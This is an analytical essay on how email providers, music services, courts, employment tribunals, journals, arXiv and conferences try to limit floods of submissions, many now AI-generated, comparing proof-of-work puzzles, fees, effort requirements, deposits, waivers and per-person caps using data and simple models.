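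Laurie and Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. They estimated that an average computer sent 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. A spammer who bought computers would need to earn about $2 a day from each one to cover its running costs and a salary. Spammers had once charged 0.1 cents per email, and might do so again if puzzles made spam scarce. At that price, 2,000 emails a day would earn the $2, so each puzzle would have to take at least

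86,400 seconds in a day / 2,000 emails = 43 seconds.

This limit is 33 times the average legitimate use. But a spammer would choose fast computers, and even the puzzles whose speed varied least between computers ran four times faster on some than on others. Allowing for this, the limit is only eight times the average.

Hijacked computers made it even harder to set a puzzle that would limit spammers without also limiting legitimate senders. Suppose the aim is to hold spam to 1 percent of legitimate email, or 250 million messages a day, and spammers control a million machines. Each machine can then send no more than 250 emails a day, which requires a puzzle that takes 346 seconds per email. That limit is only about four times the average legitimate use.

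Some people send much more email than average. In one day's records from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, 0.6 percent sent more than eight times the average and 1.6 percent sent more than four times. Many people switch on their computers only when they have emails to send, so their computers can't spread the puzzles over a whole day. With hourly limits, the scheme would have hindered 5 or 13 percent of customers, depending on the limit.

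In the first version of their analysis, from May 2004, Laurie and Clayton concluded that proof of work would not solve the spam problem. In September, they corrected an arithmetic error and narrowed the claim to simple schemes in which senders must solve a puzzle for every email. Back had objected that a scheme could require a puzzle only when senders first contacted someone. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that such variants might change the numbers but would add many complications.

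Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, proposed making the amount of computation required to send an email depend on the sender's reputation. In the simpler of their two schemes, a new sender spends 350 seconds of computing time on each of the first 14 emails, or 82 minutes in total. The requirement then falls to 10 seconds per email, but returns to 350 as soon as a filter identifies one of the sender's emails as spam. To show why new senders deserve suspicion, they cite data in which about 30 percent of email came from computers that the system had not seen before, and more than 95 percent of that mail was spam or otherwise malicious.

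This fixes the main flaw, since established senders would hardly notice the puzzle. But the scheme needs a filter that catches 98 or 99 percent of spam, and a provider with such a filter can just move those messages to a junk folder. The puzzle would add some deterrence, but every mail system would have to support it.

Dwork's view of the objection is unclear. CircleID reported that Dwork agreed hijacked computers made the idea unusable. But in *Proof of Work is the worst way to do a BlockChain*, Clayton recalled Dwork being entirely positive about it at a 2004 conference.

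The calculation suggests that a charge on submissions can work only if unwanted senders bear it themselves and send far more than ordinary users do. Email did not meet the first condition because spammers could use other people's computers. Institutions that charge money avoid that problem, but the second condition can still fail, because someone who files one weak lawsuit files no more than someone with a strong case.

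### What AI changes about spam

Cheap AI writing makes little difference to the crudest spam, because Storm's templates already produced endless variations for almost nothing. If an AI system wrote each email for a hundredth of a cent, a million emails would cost $100 to write but earn only about $4 at the pharmacy's response rate.

AI is more useful for messages that earn more per success. If a fraudster can take $5,000 from each victim, one success in 50 million emails covers the cost of $100 per million. Tailoring the message to the recipient should raise the success rate well above that, and it also makes filtering harder. A provider can recognise a campaign when a million people receive similar emails, but has much less evidence when one accounts clerk receives a plausible request that nobody else has seen.

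### Clarkesworld's closed door

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped taking submissions in 2023 because of a problem much like spam. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* reports that many people appeared to have pasted the magazine's detailed story guidelines into a chatbot and submitted the result. The magazine later reopened, saying it had an adequate way to tell human-written stories from AI-written ones. According to a reader's comment on the essay, it doesn't advertise the method. Secrecy makes the method harder to evade, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how many human authors the magazine wrongly rejects.

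Schneier and Sanders doubt that any editor or software can keep distinguishing human writing from AI writing. They expect magazines that want only human writing to eventually accept work only from authors they trust. Mail providers similarly began to distrust unknown computers. But nearly all email from those computers was malicious, whereas a magazine that turns away unknown writers loses some of the people it hopes to discover.

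### Deezer's 90,000 songs a day

Music streaming provides the best current measurements of a receiver that can ignore most of what it is sent. In January 2025, when the French service Deezer introduced a tool for detecting fully AI-generated songs, it was receiving about 10,000 of them a day. Music Business Worldwide's *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer* reported that the daily number had reached 30,000 by September. It passed 50,000 in November, according to Deezer (2025), and was 75,000 in April 2026, according to Mixmag. Deezer reported nearly 90,000 in October 2026.

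| Date | AI songs per day | Share of uploads | Share of streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | About 0.5% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | Not reported |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | Not reported |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 1–3% |
| October 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Over half on peak days | 1–3% |

Even the small share of streams overstates how much people listen to these songs. Many uploaders use software to play their own tracks and collect royalties. TechCentral.ie (2026) reports that Deezer identifies 85 percent of AI song streams as fraudulent and pays nothing for them. If so, genuine listening to AI songs makes up less than half a percent of all streams.

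Deezer labels AI songs and keeps them out of its recommendations, but this may not be the only reason so few people play them. The two shares in the table aren't directly comparable, because uploads include only new songs, while streams include the whole catalogue, with decades of hits. Most new songs by unknown musicians also find few listeners. Measuring the effect of Deezer's policy would require comparing AI songs with new human-made songs that it also didn't recommend.

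Withholding royalties resembles the pressure on spammers' banks, but it hasn't stopped the uploads, possibly because people can send the same song to several services, so one service's refusal to pay barely changes what they can expect to earn. Deezer has instead succeeded in keeping the songs from reaching listeners, as email providers have with spam. A researcher at the company told Michigan Public (2025) that much of this music was essentially spam.

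### Why a court can't work like a spam filter

Nobody at Deezer has to listen to the 90,000 songs, which would take 4,500 hours to play at three minutes each. Songs and emails can be processed with almost no human time per item, so their number can keep growing. But a court must decide every properly filed complaint, and a journal owes its authors at least a reply. As long as a person has to make each decision, more submissions mean more work.

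Filtering mistakes are also much worse in court. Liu and Camp assume that filters wrongly flag about 1 percent of legitimate email. The recipient can usually find the message in the junk folder, and the sender can call or write again. If a court wrongly turned away 1 percent of the 41,490 self-represented cases that American federal courts received in 2025, about 415 people would lose their chance to be heard, and some would miss a legal deadline.

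Courts would also find filtering harder than mail providers do, because a complaint written with AI may describe a real injustice. A mail provider can block bulk advertising from strangers without judging the product, since people don't want it however well written it is. Block lists work because one computer sends thousands of messages, whereas much of the growth in federal court cases seems to come from people who haven't sued before.

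There also isn't always a payment to cut off. The curl project could stop paying for bug reports, and Deezer can withhold royalties, but a journal doesn't control the rewards that universities give its authors. A court can't remove the reward at all, because people go there to get compensation for valid claims.

Employers and magazines are closer to email providers, because they may reject an application or a story without giving a reason, so they can use more of the methods of spam filtering. But filtering errors harm them more, since they are looking for a few excellent submissions and may never learn which ones they missed. Email users can correct a filter within minutes by marking a message as spam or moving it out of the junk folder, while an employer seldom finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

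## Do fees and deliberate effort deter weak submissions without shutting out good ones?

A fee leaves senders to judge whether their own submissions are worth sending, instead of relying on a filter to tell weak ones from strong ones. In the earlier example of 500 candidates, a $100 fee would raise the cost of submitting from $50 to $150. That would keep out all 400 weak candidates, who can expect to gain only $100, and still leave the strong ones $850 ahead.

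The fee works this well only because the candidates differ in nothing but their chance of success. Real senders also differ in how much they stand to win and how hard they find it to pay. Write F for the fee and m for how heavily each dollar weighs on the sender, with m equal to 1 for someone with comfortable savings and higher for someone without. A person then submits if

p × V > c + m × F.

With the $100 fee, a strong candidate whose prize is worth only $250 stays out, because a 50 percent chance of it is worth $125. A strong candidate for the full prize who has no savings also stays out if each dollar matters ten times as much to them. A fee therefore selects for merit only when senders' chances of winning differ much more than the value of their prizes or their ability to pay.

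### Employment tribunal fees in Britain

British employment tribunals hear disputes over dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. They were free until July 2013, when the government introduced fees to recover part of the tribunals' cost, encourage settlement and deter weak claims. The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of UNISON) (Appellant) v Lord Chancellor (Respondent)* (2017) puts the total fee for a single claimant at £390 for simple "type A" claims, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for "type B" claims, such as unfair dismissal and discrimination. Claimants paid part of the fee when they filed and the rest before a hearing.

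The government's two forecasts, described in Employment Cases Update's *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor [2017] UKSC 51* (2017), assumed that claims would fall by 1 or 5 percent for every £100 of fee. The higher figure implies a fall of about 20 percent for type A claims. But according to the Ministry of Justice's *Review of the introduction of fees in the Employment Tribunals* (2017), type A complaints fell by 69 percent in the first year and type B complaints by 61 percent.

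The table shows claims by individuals, leaving out group cases, whose numbers vary widely.

| Period | Fees | Individual claims per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Year to June 2013 | No | About 13,500 |
| Year to September 2014 | Yes | About 4,500 |
| Year to September 2015 | Yes | About 4,250 |
| April–June 2018 | No | 10,996 |
| January–March 2019 | No | 9,500 |

The Ministry of Justice estimated that an improving economy would have reduced these claims by about 8 percent anyway. From 2014, claimants also had to contact Acas, a free conciliation service, before filing, which must have kept some disputes out of the tribunals. But it is hard to attribute most of the fall to conciliation, because claims rebounded after the Supreme Court struck down the fees in July 2017, even though the conciliation rule stayed. New Law Journal's *Claims have risen since fees ended* (2018) reports that individual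 claims in April–June 2018 were 165 percent higher than a year earlier. That took them back to about 80 percent of their level before fees.

Capacity didn't recover as quickly. By early 2019, the number of unresolved individual claims had grown 39 percent in a year, and the average case took 33 weeks, up from 27, according to the Law Gazette (2019).

### Did the fees remove weak claims?

The share of complaints that succeeded fell after the fees were introduced, whereas it should have risen if the fees had mainly deterred people with weak cases. It went from 16 percent in June 2013 to 12 percent by January 2014, and was about 13 percent in September 2015. The share that failed rose from around 20 percent in October 2012 to over 30 percent two years later. Because this trend had begun before the fees, the Ministry of Justice concluded that they had made no significant difference to outcomes.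 In court, the government accepted that there was no basis for saying that only stronger cases were going ahead.

Success rates are an imperfect measure of merit. Employers may have settled the strongest cases through Acas before workers filed claims, leaving weaker ones for the tribunals. But some commentators told the Ministry of Justice that employers were delaying negotiations to see whether the worker would pay the fee. Either way, there is no sign of the improvement the fees were meant to bring.

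The fees deterred people with small claims. A worker with a 70 percent chance of recovering £500 in wages can expect £350 on average, which is less than the £390 fee. Someone with a 10 percent chance of winning £20,000 for discrimination can expect £2,000, more than the £1,200 fee, so has reason to go ahead despite a much weaker case. Tribunals normally ordered losing employers to refund the fee, which should have helped strong claimants most. But only about half of successful claimants received their awards in full, and around a third received nothing.

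Small claims became scarce after the fees were introduced. The share of successful race discrimination claims that led to awards below £3,000 fell from 34 percent before the fees to 8 percent in 2015/16. When the fees ended, complaints about unpaid wages jumped from 549 in July 2017 to 2,926 in August (Faragher, 2017). Some of the August claimants may have been waiting for the ruling, but there were still 2,027 complaints in September.

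### Why the Supreme Court struck the fees down

The Ministry of Justice estimated that between 3,000 and 8,000 people a year dropped a dispute and told Acas's researchers they had done so because they couldn't afford the fee. The government argued that nobody had shown these people were unable to pay, and the ministry suggested that some of them could have cut back on non-essential spending.

The Supreme Court rejected this reasoning. It held that fees must be affordable "in the sense that they can reasonably be afforded", without people giving up an acceptable standard of living. One hypothetical claimant it considered was a single mother working full-time as a university secretary. Even on the government's figures, she would have had to give up all spending on clothes, personal goods and social life for three and a half months to bring a type B claim, which is longer than the three months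 most claimants had to file.

The court also held that a fee can block access to justice even when people can afford it, if it makes a claim not worth bringing. No sensible person would pay £390 to pursue a £500 claim without being almost certain of winning and being paid. The court accepted that deterring weak claims was a legitimate aim, but found no evidence that fees had to be this high to achieve it.

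In the ruling, the judges pointed out that employers respect workers' rights partly because any worker could bring a claim. The government had assumed that a claim benefits only the people involved, and so that free tribunals encourage wasteful use. The judges' point applies to fees in general. If a submission can help people other than the sender, a fee that charges for the reader's time but ignores this wider benefit will be too high. This argument is strong for courts and some research, but weak for job applications.

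Individual claims to employment tribunals rose 28 percent in a year while the number resolved fell 6 percent, according to Young's *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims* (2026). Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* describes judges' warnings that AI is adding to both the volume and the complexity of submissions. However, judges call the evidence on complexity anecdotal, according to EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026). The backlog also grew because tribunals resolved fewer cases, so AI-written claims can't fully explain it.

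In 2024 the previous government consulted on a flat £55 fee for bringing a case, with help for people on low incomes. In October 2025 the justice secretary, David Lammy, ruled out any return to fees after protests from trade unions (HR Grapevine's *'A basic right'* (2025)). He promised that bringing a case would "remain free" (quoted in the Law Gazette (2025)). A £55 fee would have left the £500 wage claim worth pursuing, but it would have done little to stop a hopeless claim for a large sum, since a 1 percent chance of £20,000 is worth £200.

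### Fees for prisoners in the United States

Congress imposed a harsher combination of hurdles in the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. Prisoners had been filing tens of thousands of federal lawsuits a year over their treatment, mostly without lawyers, and courts could waive the filing fee for those with no money. Under the act, even the poorest prisoners owe the full fee and pay it in instalments, generally 20 percent of each month's income. In the late 1990s, when the fee was $150, a prisoner who received $20 a month would have paid $4 a month for over three years.

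The act also requires prisoners to complete the prison's own complaints procedure before suing. A prisoner who has had three cases dismissed as frivolous or legally inadequate must pay the whole fee in advance, unless they are in imminent danger of serious physical injury. The act limits damages for purely emotional harm and how much a losing defendant must pay the prisoner's lawyer.

The law professor Margo Schlanger found in *Inmate Litigation* (2003) that filings fell 43 percent in about five years while the number of people behind bars grew 23 percent. That works out to a drop of roughly 54 percent in filings per prisoner. Supporters of the Prison Litigation Reform Act had hoped for fewer and better cases, but Schlanger and Shay reported in *Preserving the Rule of Law in America's Jails and Prisons* (2008) that the remaining cases were less successful than before, with more dismissed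 and fewer settled.

This result is even harder to interpret than the British one. A prisoner with a good case can now lose it by missing a deadline in the prison's complaints procedure, so success rates could fall even if the claims had improved. The fee took effect alongside the other hurdles, so nobody can say how much of the fall in filings it caused. Still, filings per prisoner halved and a smaller share succeeded, so the number of successful cases per prisoner must have fallen by more than half. Unless prisons suddenly began treating people much better, the act kept out many valid claims along with the frivolous ones.

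### What journals charge

Fees should be easier to defend at journals, where nobody has a constitutional right to a review and universities often pay. *California Management Review* introduced a submission fee on September 1, 2026. Lawford reports that the journal cited a sharp increase in manuscripts and said its existing limits on submissions had proved insufficient. The fee has been in place for three months, which is too short to judge its effect on the quality of papers, since many will still be under review.

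*Management Science* introduced a $79 submission fee in August 2025 for a different reason, to pay for checks on authors' data and code. Its publisher, INFORMS, surveyed nearly 1,700 researchers and then set the fee just high enough to cover those checks. INFORMS says in its *Submission Fee FAQ* (2025) that it doesn't expect the fee to discourage submissions. That is plausible, because an author with a 1 percent chance of acceptance would still find the fee worth paying if publication were worth more than $7,900 to them, and a paper in a leading journal can be worth far more than that to a career.

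Submission fees reduce the total demand for reviewers only if they persuade some authors to try fewer journals, according to Lawford's summary of Fourie (2026). Suppose an author will try up to five journals, each of which asks two reviewers for a report. If each journal charges $100 and the author still tries all five, the journals collect $500 and reviewers write ten reports, as they would have without the fees. If the author gives up after the third rejection, reviewers write four fewer reports. A single journal's fee can therefore reduce the load on its own reviewers but increase it at other journals, because authors can submit their papers there instead.

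A model by Lopez-Lira and Seyfi (2026) gives a more optimistic result. In Achim's summary, well-chosen fees can prevent the losses that an AI-driven rise in submissions would otherwise cause. Setting the right fee is difficult because an editor would need to know how much each extra paper delays the others and how authors would respond, whereas *Management Science* worked from a survey and a budget. The British government had forecasts, but its fees deterred several times as many type A claimants as it expected.

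Achim suggests charging more for more ambitious papers. In the earlier example, a weaker researcher would work up to ten extra hours to pass as a stronger one, but with AI needed only 1.5. A surcharge as burdensome as another 8.5 hours of work would make the imitation pointless again. In Achim's example with two types of researcher, once research takes little enough effort, such fees can fully restore the treatment an editor would choose if quality were visible. These fees replace the effort that AI has removed, so they rely on researchers finding them about equally burdensome.

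Lawford's model shows how fees can shut out good authors. Suppose a journal can review an average of two papers per author. All authors are equally good, but half can pay the fee from research budgets, while the other half pay it themselves and feel each dollar twice as much. If each author has four papers ready and the journal sets a fee that keeps the average at two, the funded authors submit about 2.7 each and the others about 1.3. If AI raises the number of papers to eight each, the journal has to raise the fee by half to keep the same average. The funded authors then submit four each and the others none.

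As AI helps people produce more papers, a submission fee increasingly sorts them by their authors' budgets. This effect depends on a limit to how valuable a paper can be, since an unfunded author with an exceptional result would probably still find the money.

### Charging in effort instead of money

Receivers can also require time or effort. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982), the economists Nichols and Zeckhauser explained why a government might deliberately make a benefit inconvenient to claim. This inconvenience, called an ordeal, deters some applicants. Suppose a food parcel worth $20 requires an hour in a queue. Someone who earns $10 an hour will wait and someone who earns $50 will not, so the parcels go to poorer people without anyone checking incomes. The drawback is that the hour is wasted, whereas a fee gives the institution money to spend.

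A field experiment in 400 Indonesian villages supports the idea. *Self-Targeting* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2016) studied a cash programme for poor families. In some villages, officials assessed households' assets without waiting for them to apply. In others, people had to go to a registration site for an interview before facing the same test. Recipients were substantially poorer in the villages where people had to apply. Most better-off households expected to fail the test, so a small inconvenience kept them away. A longer trip did not improve the results further.

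Evidence from the United States points the other way. In *Who Is Screened Out?*, Deshpande and Li (2019) studied the closure of local Social Security Administration offices that helped people apply for disability benefits. Applications in the surrounding areas fell by about 10 percent, but the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 percent. If 50 out of 100 applicants had succeeded before, 42 out of 90 would succeed after the closures. The effects were especially large for people with little education and low earnings. Some of the people who lost out may have still applied but filled in the forms badly without help, and rejecting them for that reason is no better a way to select recipients than deterring them from applying.

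In Indonesia, the trip was a nuisance to everyone, and people with little chance of qualifying had the least reason to make it. An American disability application, by contrast, is long and complicated, and the illness or lack of schooling that makes someone need the benefit can also make the form harder to complete. The Indonesian design also depended on unqualified people correctly expecting to be rejected. Researchers tend to overestimate their chances of acceptance, so they might be harder to discourage.

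### What remains of an ordeal when AI fills in the form?

When a submission process deters people by making them write, AI removes most of that burden. An AI agent can complete a long form, answer follow-up questions and check a website every hour for an open appointment. Adding more questions will mainly burden the people who still write their own answers.

This would help the disability claimants. A chatbot that explains the form could replace some of the help that the closed offices gave, and many of the extra applications would come from people who qualify. An institution that has used complicated forms to limit its workload would then have to pay for the assessments it had been avoiding.

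In the Indonesian case, if an AI agent could have applied on a household's behalf in a minute, better-off families would have had little reason to stay away, since even a 1 percent chance of getting the money would have been worth taking. Officials would then have had to assess nearly everyone, and because any test is sometimes wrong, more of the money would have gone to people who didn't need it.

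Some kinds of effort still require the person, because an agent can't travel to an interview, sit a supervised exam or appear at a hearing for them. A short conversation about the submission is probably the most useful of these, because it takes less effort from someone who did the work than from someone who has to learn it first. It also gives the receiver new information, which a queue doesn't. But it takes up the receiver's time too, so it is more practical for a shortlist than for a large number of submissions. Attending in person is also hardest for people who are disabled, live far away or care for someone at home, and a disability office that required it would repeat the American mistake.

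Waiting is another burden that AI can't shorten for the sender. Economists have long argued that slow journals discourage authors from sending weak papers, and Lawford cites a 2013 model by Cotton in which a moderate fee combined with a moderate delay screens best. Delay deters authors because a paper under review at one journal normally can't go to another. But as in Bichler and Gopal's model, waiting hardly bothers people who mass-produce papers, so when AI makes papers easy to write, delay becomes a weaker deterrent and may even have the opposite effect.

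### Deposits and waivers

A refundable deposit can spare good submissions most of the charge. If D is the deposit and q is the chance of getting it back, the expected charge is

(1 − q) × D.

Suppose a receiver asks for a $200 deposit and refunds it whenever the submission is reasonable, even if it doesn't win. A strong candidate with a 95 percent chance of a refund can expect to lose $10. A weak candidate with a 40 percent chance can expect to lose $120. If they would otherwise expect to gain only $50 from submitting, they stay out. A flat $120 fee would also deter weak candidates, but every strong candidate would have to pay it too.

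Under the tribunal fees, claimants got their money back only if they won and the employer paid, so people with sound but uncertain cases risked losing the fee. If the institution had refunded the fee for any case that deserved a proper hearing, the refund would not have depended on winning or on the employer paying. But an institution that offers such refunds must still read each submission to decide, and it has a financial reason to be strict.

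Deposits can still shut out good cases, because someone without $200 can't lend it to a court for six months. Employment tribunals reserve deposits for weak claims. If a judge thinks an allegation has little reasonable prospect of success, they can ask what the claimant can afford and order a deposit of up to £1,000 as a condition of continuing with it. People with reasonable claims pay nothing, but a judge has to study the case first, so the deposit saves hearings without reducing the initial reading.

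Fee waivers deal with poverty more directly, if people use them. The British government expected 77 percent of claimants to qualify for full or partial help with tribunal fees, but in the first months only 15 percent of claims received any. The Ministry of Justice blamed poor awareness and confusing guidance, and after it simplified the scheme the share reached 29 percent in early 2016. A worker whose household had £3,000 in savings, perhaps from a redundancy payment, also got no help with most fees, however low their income. Because the difficulty of applying screened out people the waiver was meant to help, a chatbot that fills in forms could make the fee fairer.

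*Management Science*, by contrast, waives its fee for any author who ticks a box to say they can't pay. They don't have to give a reason, and the editors never find out. INFORMS members and authors in poorer countries are exempt. This protects access very well, but the fee can deter weak submissions only while most people are honest, and someone who mass-produces papers can tick the box every time.

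IJCAI-ECAI 2026, an AI conference, based its fee waiver on how many papers authors submitted instead of on their income. Zachariah (2025), who was sceptical of the flat rate, reports in *The Price of Peer Review* that the conference charged $100 per paper but nothing if none of the authors appeared on another submission. The waiver spares a newcomer with a single paper, without requiring proof of low income. However, a student loses it as soon as a co-author submits something else, and $100 per paper is a small sum to a well-funded laboratory with 20 papers.

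Making the first submission free also doesn't deter people who submit only once, and they seem to account for much of the growth in American federal court cases. Courts would have to charge for a first filing to deter these people, many of whom may have valid claims.

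## Do caps and limited priority signals reduce the load?

A submission cap, or quota, limits how many submissions one person may make in a given period. Senders pay no money, but each submission uses up a chance to send something else. An author with ten finished papers and two permitted submissions has to hold back eight. This can improve what the journal receives even if it doesn't know how good the papers are or whether AI wrote them.

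### How a cap selects papers

Lawford models an author who has M papers and may submit K of them. Suppose each paper's value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the author submits everything, the expected average is 0.5. If the author submits only the best K, it is

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)).

If an author has four papers, the best has an expected value of 0.8 and the second best 0.6, so an author who may submit two sends papers averaging 0.70. If the author has ten papers, the best two average about 0.86. Going from four papers to ten would give reviewers six more to read without a cap, but with the cap they still read two, which now have a higher expected value.

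Under a cap, a new paper gets submitted only if it replaces a worse one. The selection therefore can't get worse, even if the extra papers are weak and AI doesn't improve anyone's research.

The drawback is that nobody sees some good papers. In the example, the third-best of ten papers has an expected value of 0.73, slightly more than the average paper from an author who had only four to choose from. The gain is also smaller when authors finish papers one at a time, because they don't yet know what else they will have later in the year.

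A cap makes people choose among their own papers, but it doesn't select between people. Under a cap of two, someone with two poor papers can submit both, while someone with five excellent ones has to hold back three. A cap would have kept out none of the 400 weak candidates in the earlier example, because each had only one submission to make.

### When a cap works better than a fee

A fee is more flexible than a cap, since an author with five excellent papers can pay to submit all five. Lawford compares a cap with a fee that results in the same number of submissions. Suppose authors have ten papers each and reviewers can read an average of two per author. If the fee deters all authors equally, they submit only papers worth more than 0.8. These papers have an average value of 0.90, compared with 0.86 under the cap.

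The comparison can reverse when the fee deters some authors more than others. Write d for the share of an author's papers that the fee keeps back. The cap does at least as well if

variance of d + 2 × covariance of d and author quality ≥ K(M − K) / (M²(M + 1)).

Author quality here means how good a person's papers generally are. In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.015. If quality doesn't differ between authors, the covariance is zero and only the variance matters:

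| Papers kept back by each half of the authors | Average value with the fee | Average value with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 70% and 90% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 65% and 95% | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The cap works better than the fee once each dollar matters about 36 percent more to one half of the authors than to the other half. Research budgets differ by far more than that. The case for a cap is stronger still if the authors whom the fee deters most also write the best papers, and weaker if well-funded laboratories write them.

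In the earlier example, the submission fee led authors without research budgets to stop submitting once everyone had eight papers. The average quality of submitted papers is 0.75 under that fee and 0.83 under an equivalent cap. When each author has 100 papers, both averages are about 0.98, but the fee still leaves half of the authors with nothing under review. As AI helps people write more papers, the argument for a cap therefore depends more on fairness and less on quality.

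### Can authors rank their own papers?

Authors only need to know how their papers compare, not how good each one is. The earlier conference survey showed that authors are overconfident, but an author who overrates all their papers equally can still rank them correctly.

Rastogi and colleagues (2024), who ran that survey, also asked authors to rank their papers. The rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions about a third of the time, compared with half for random guessing. Co-authors disagreed with each other about as often as the rankings conflicted with the decisions. Lawford cites a more favourable result from the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where authors' rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Authors may have promoted their favourite papers, which would bring those papers more citations, but the result still suggests that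 authors know something about their papers that reviewers don't.

These authors presumably understood their own papers. ICLR, a leading AI conference, warned when explaining its 2027 caps that people can now use AI to produce something resembling a paper without being able to verify its main claims. Such people have little basis for choosing the best of ten papers, so a cap would limit how many they submit without improving the selection. Lawford also assumes that authors most want to submit their most valuable papers. An author who thinks reviewers prefer fashionable topics may hold back a better paper on an unfashionable one.

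### The caps of 2025 and 2026

Several institutions have introduced caps since 2025:

| Receiver | Limit per person |
|---|---|
| NIH, the main American funder of medical research | 6 grant applications a year |
| arXiv | 2 submissions a month, with no more than 3 active at once |
| STOC 2027, a theoretical computer science conference | 5 papers |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers, or 1 if none of its authors is qualified to review |
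| *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) | 2 papers a year for someone who writes alone, more with co-authors |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART) | 3 papers a year, and none after 2 desk rejections |
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 new papers in 24 months |

Some of these limits affect very few people. When NIH announced its cap in 2025, it said one researcher had submitted more than 40 applications in a single round, but few applications came from people who averaged more than six a year. Fewer than 0.2 percent of ICLR's authors had more than 20 papers the year before its 20-paper limit. The organisers called 20 far more than a reasonable number and chose it partly to protect junior researchers, who can't control which papers their supervisor joins.

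JPART's limit is much tighter. According to JPART (2026), submissions rose from 45–50 a month in autumn 2023 to 119 in April 2026. The cap took effect in July and allowed one extra submission for the rest of the year. The journal will review the cap in June 2027. The editors want authors to check their work before submitting instead of leaving this to reviewers.

STOC combines its cap with a public list of submissions and a video in which an author explains the work. The list can embarrass authors, and the video is harder to delegate to AI than the text. Publicity alone may not deter many people. ICLR has long published the names of all authors, including those of rejected papers, and its submissions kept growing.

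### A record month at arXiv

arXiv's cap took effect on October 1, 2026. Until then, moderators had decided for themselves when to restrict someone, according to Gault. Boboris describes the new rule as a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. It applies across all subjects and includes rejected papers, and the limit of three active submissions dates from 2024 (theHigherGeometer (2026)).

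Submissions still rose 4 percent that month, to the record 42,152 that Times Higher Education reported. They might have risen more without the cap, because October may be a busy month anyway. In 2024, arXiv received about 24,000 submissions in October, some 17 percent more than in September. The same increase in 2026 would have brought about 47,000, so the cap could have prevented several thousand submissions. But one earlier year isn't enough to establish a seasonal pattern, and AI has changed the underlying growth since then.

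Submissions could rise or fall in later months. An author with six finished papers in October could submit two that month, two in November and two in December, so the cap would reduce October's total but only delay the papers. But authors who keep producing more than two papers a month may eventually decide that some aren't worth one of their two monthly places.

The total also gives little information about who is submitting. arXiv complained that a small share of authors took up much of its moderators' time. If those authors went from ten papers a month to two while thousands of newcomers sent one each, submissions could rise even as the number of poor papers fell. To check whether this happened, arXiv would need to compare submissions per person, the rejection rate and the number of support tickets before and after the cap, ideally over a full year.

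### More people, more papers

A cap per person cannot limit the total when the number of people is growing. Suppose 20,000 authors send one paper a month, 5,000 send two and 2,000 send five, for a total of 40,000 papers. A cap of two cuts three papers from each author in the last group, reducing the total to 34,000. If each group then grows by 20 percent, the total rises to 40,800, which is more than before the cap. If arXiv fully enforced the two-paper limit in October, the 42,152 papers it received must have come from at least 21,000 people.

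ICLR's caps did not prevent a large rise in submissions. Submissions had already risen from 11,672 for the 2025 conference to 19,797 for 2026, according to root's forum post *Record-Breaking Submissions*. For 2027 there were about 60,000, according to the computer scientist Hiemstra (2026). The 2027 figure may include papers that ICLR later removed, whereas the 2026 figure counts only valid submissions, but this difference is unlikely to explain a threefold rise.

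The limits were too loose to stop it. An author who sent two papers in 2026 could send 20 in 2027 without breaking the rule. The stricter limit applies to papers with no author qualified to review for the conference. These made up about 20 percent of submissions in 2026, and about 40 percent of them came from authors with more than one such paper. Even removing all such papers from those authors would have cut that year's submissions by only 8 percent.

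ICLR had good reason to focus on papers without a qualified reviewer. A quarter of them were desk-rejected in 2026, and those that reached full review were accepted at about half the rate of papers whose authors were on the programme committee. But many were excellent, so a ban would have been much more harmful than a limit.

The caps also didn't make everyone check their work. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, found 20 submissions to ICLR 2027 with blank placeholders or notes admitting that some results weren't real. One described its numbers as "predicted placeholders" that the authors had to replace before submission. An author who had read the paper once before submitting it should have noticed such text. The notes don't prove that nobody ran the experiments or that AI was involved, and 20 papers out of 60,000 show little about how common the problem is.

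A growing number of senders would be an even larger problem for a court, because a cap of one case a year would stop very few first-time litigants.

### How co-authors get round a cap

arXiv counts a paper only against the person who submits it. Three co-authors can therefore send six papers a month between them by taking turns. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected large collaborations to do this. Avasthi reports that arXiv itself advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, and points out that this works just as well for a paper mill, a business that produces fake or worthless papers for sale.

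JPART closes this gap by counting each paper against every listed author. But if a professor's first three projects use up the allowance, a student working with that professor on a fourth can't submit it, even if it would be the student's first paper. *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?* (Shah, 2026) looks for a rule between these extremes.

One option is to divide each paper equally, so that a paper with five authors costs each of them a fifth of a submission. The problem is that authors can then add names to get a larger allowance. Shah's alternative relies on an existing formula for how readers divide credit, which gives the first of a authors a share of 1/H, where

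H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a.

For two authors, H is 1.5, so the first gets two-thirds of the credit. If the paper also counts as two-thirds of a submission for each author, adding a name reduces the first author's credit and submission count by the same proportion, so the author gains nothing overall. Shah then adds a fixed amount to the count for each paper, so that nobody can submit without limit by adding names.

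The table shows how many papers a year someone could submit if every paper had the same number of authors and the limit for single-author papers was two. The harmonic rule uses Shah's example, with an absolute ceiling of 20 papers.

| Rule | 1 author | 5 authors | 9 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every paper counts fully | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harmonic rule | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| TMLR's rule | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Authors share the cost equally | 2 | 10 | 18 |

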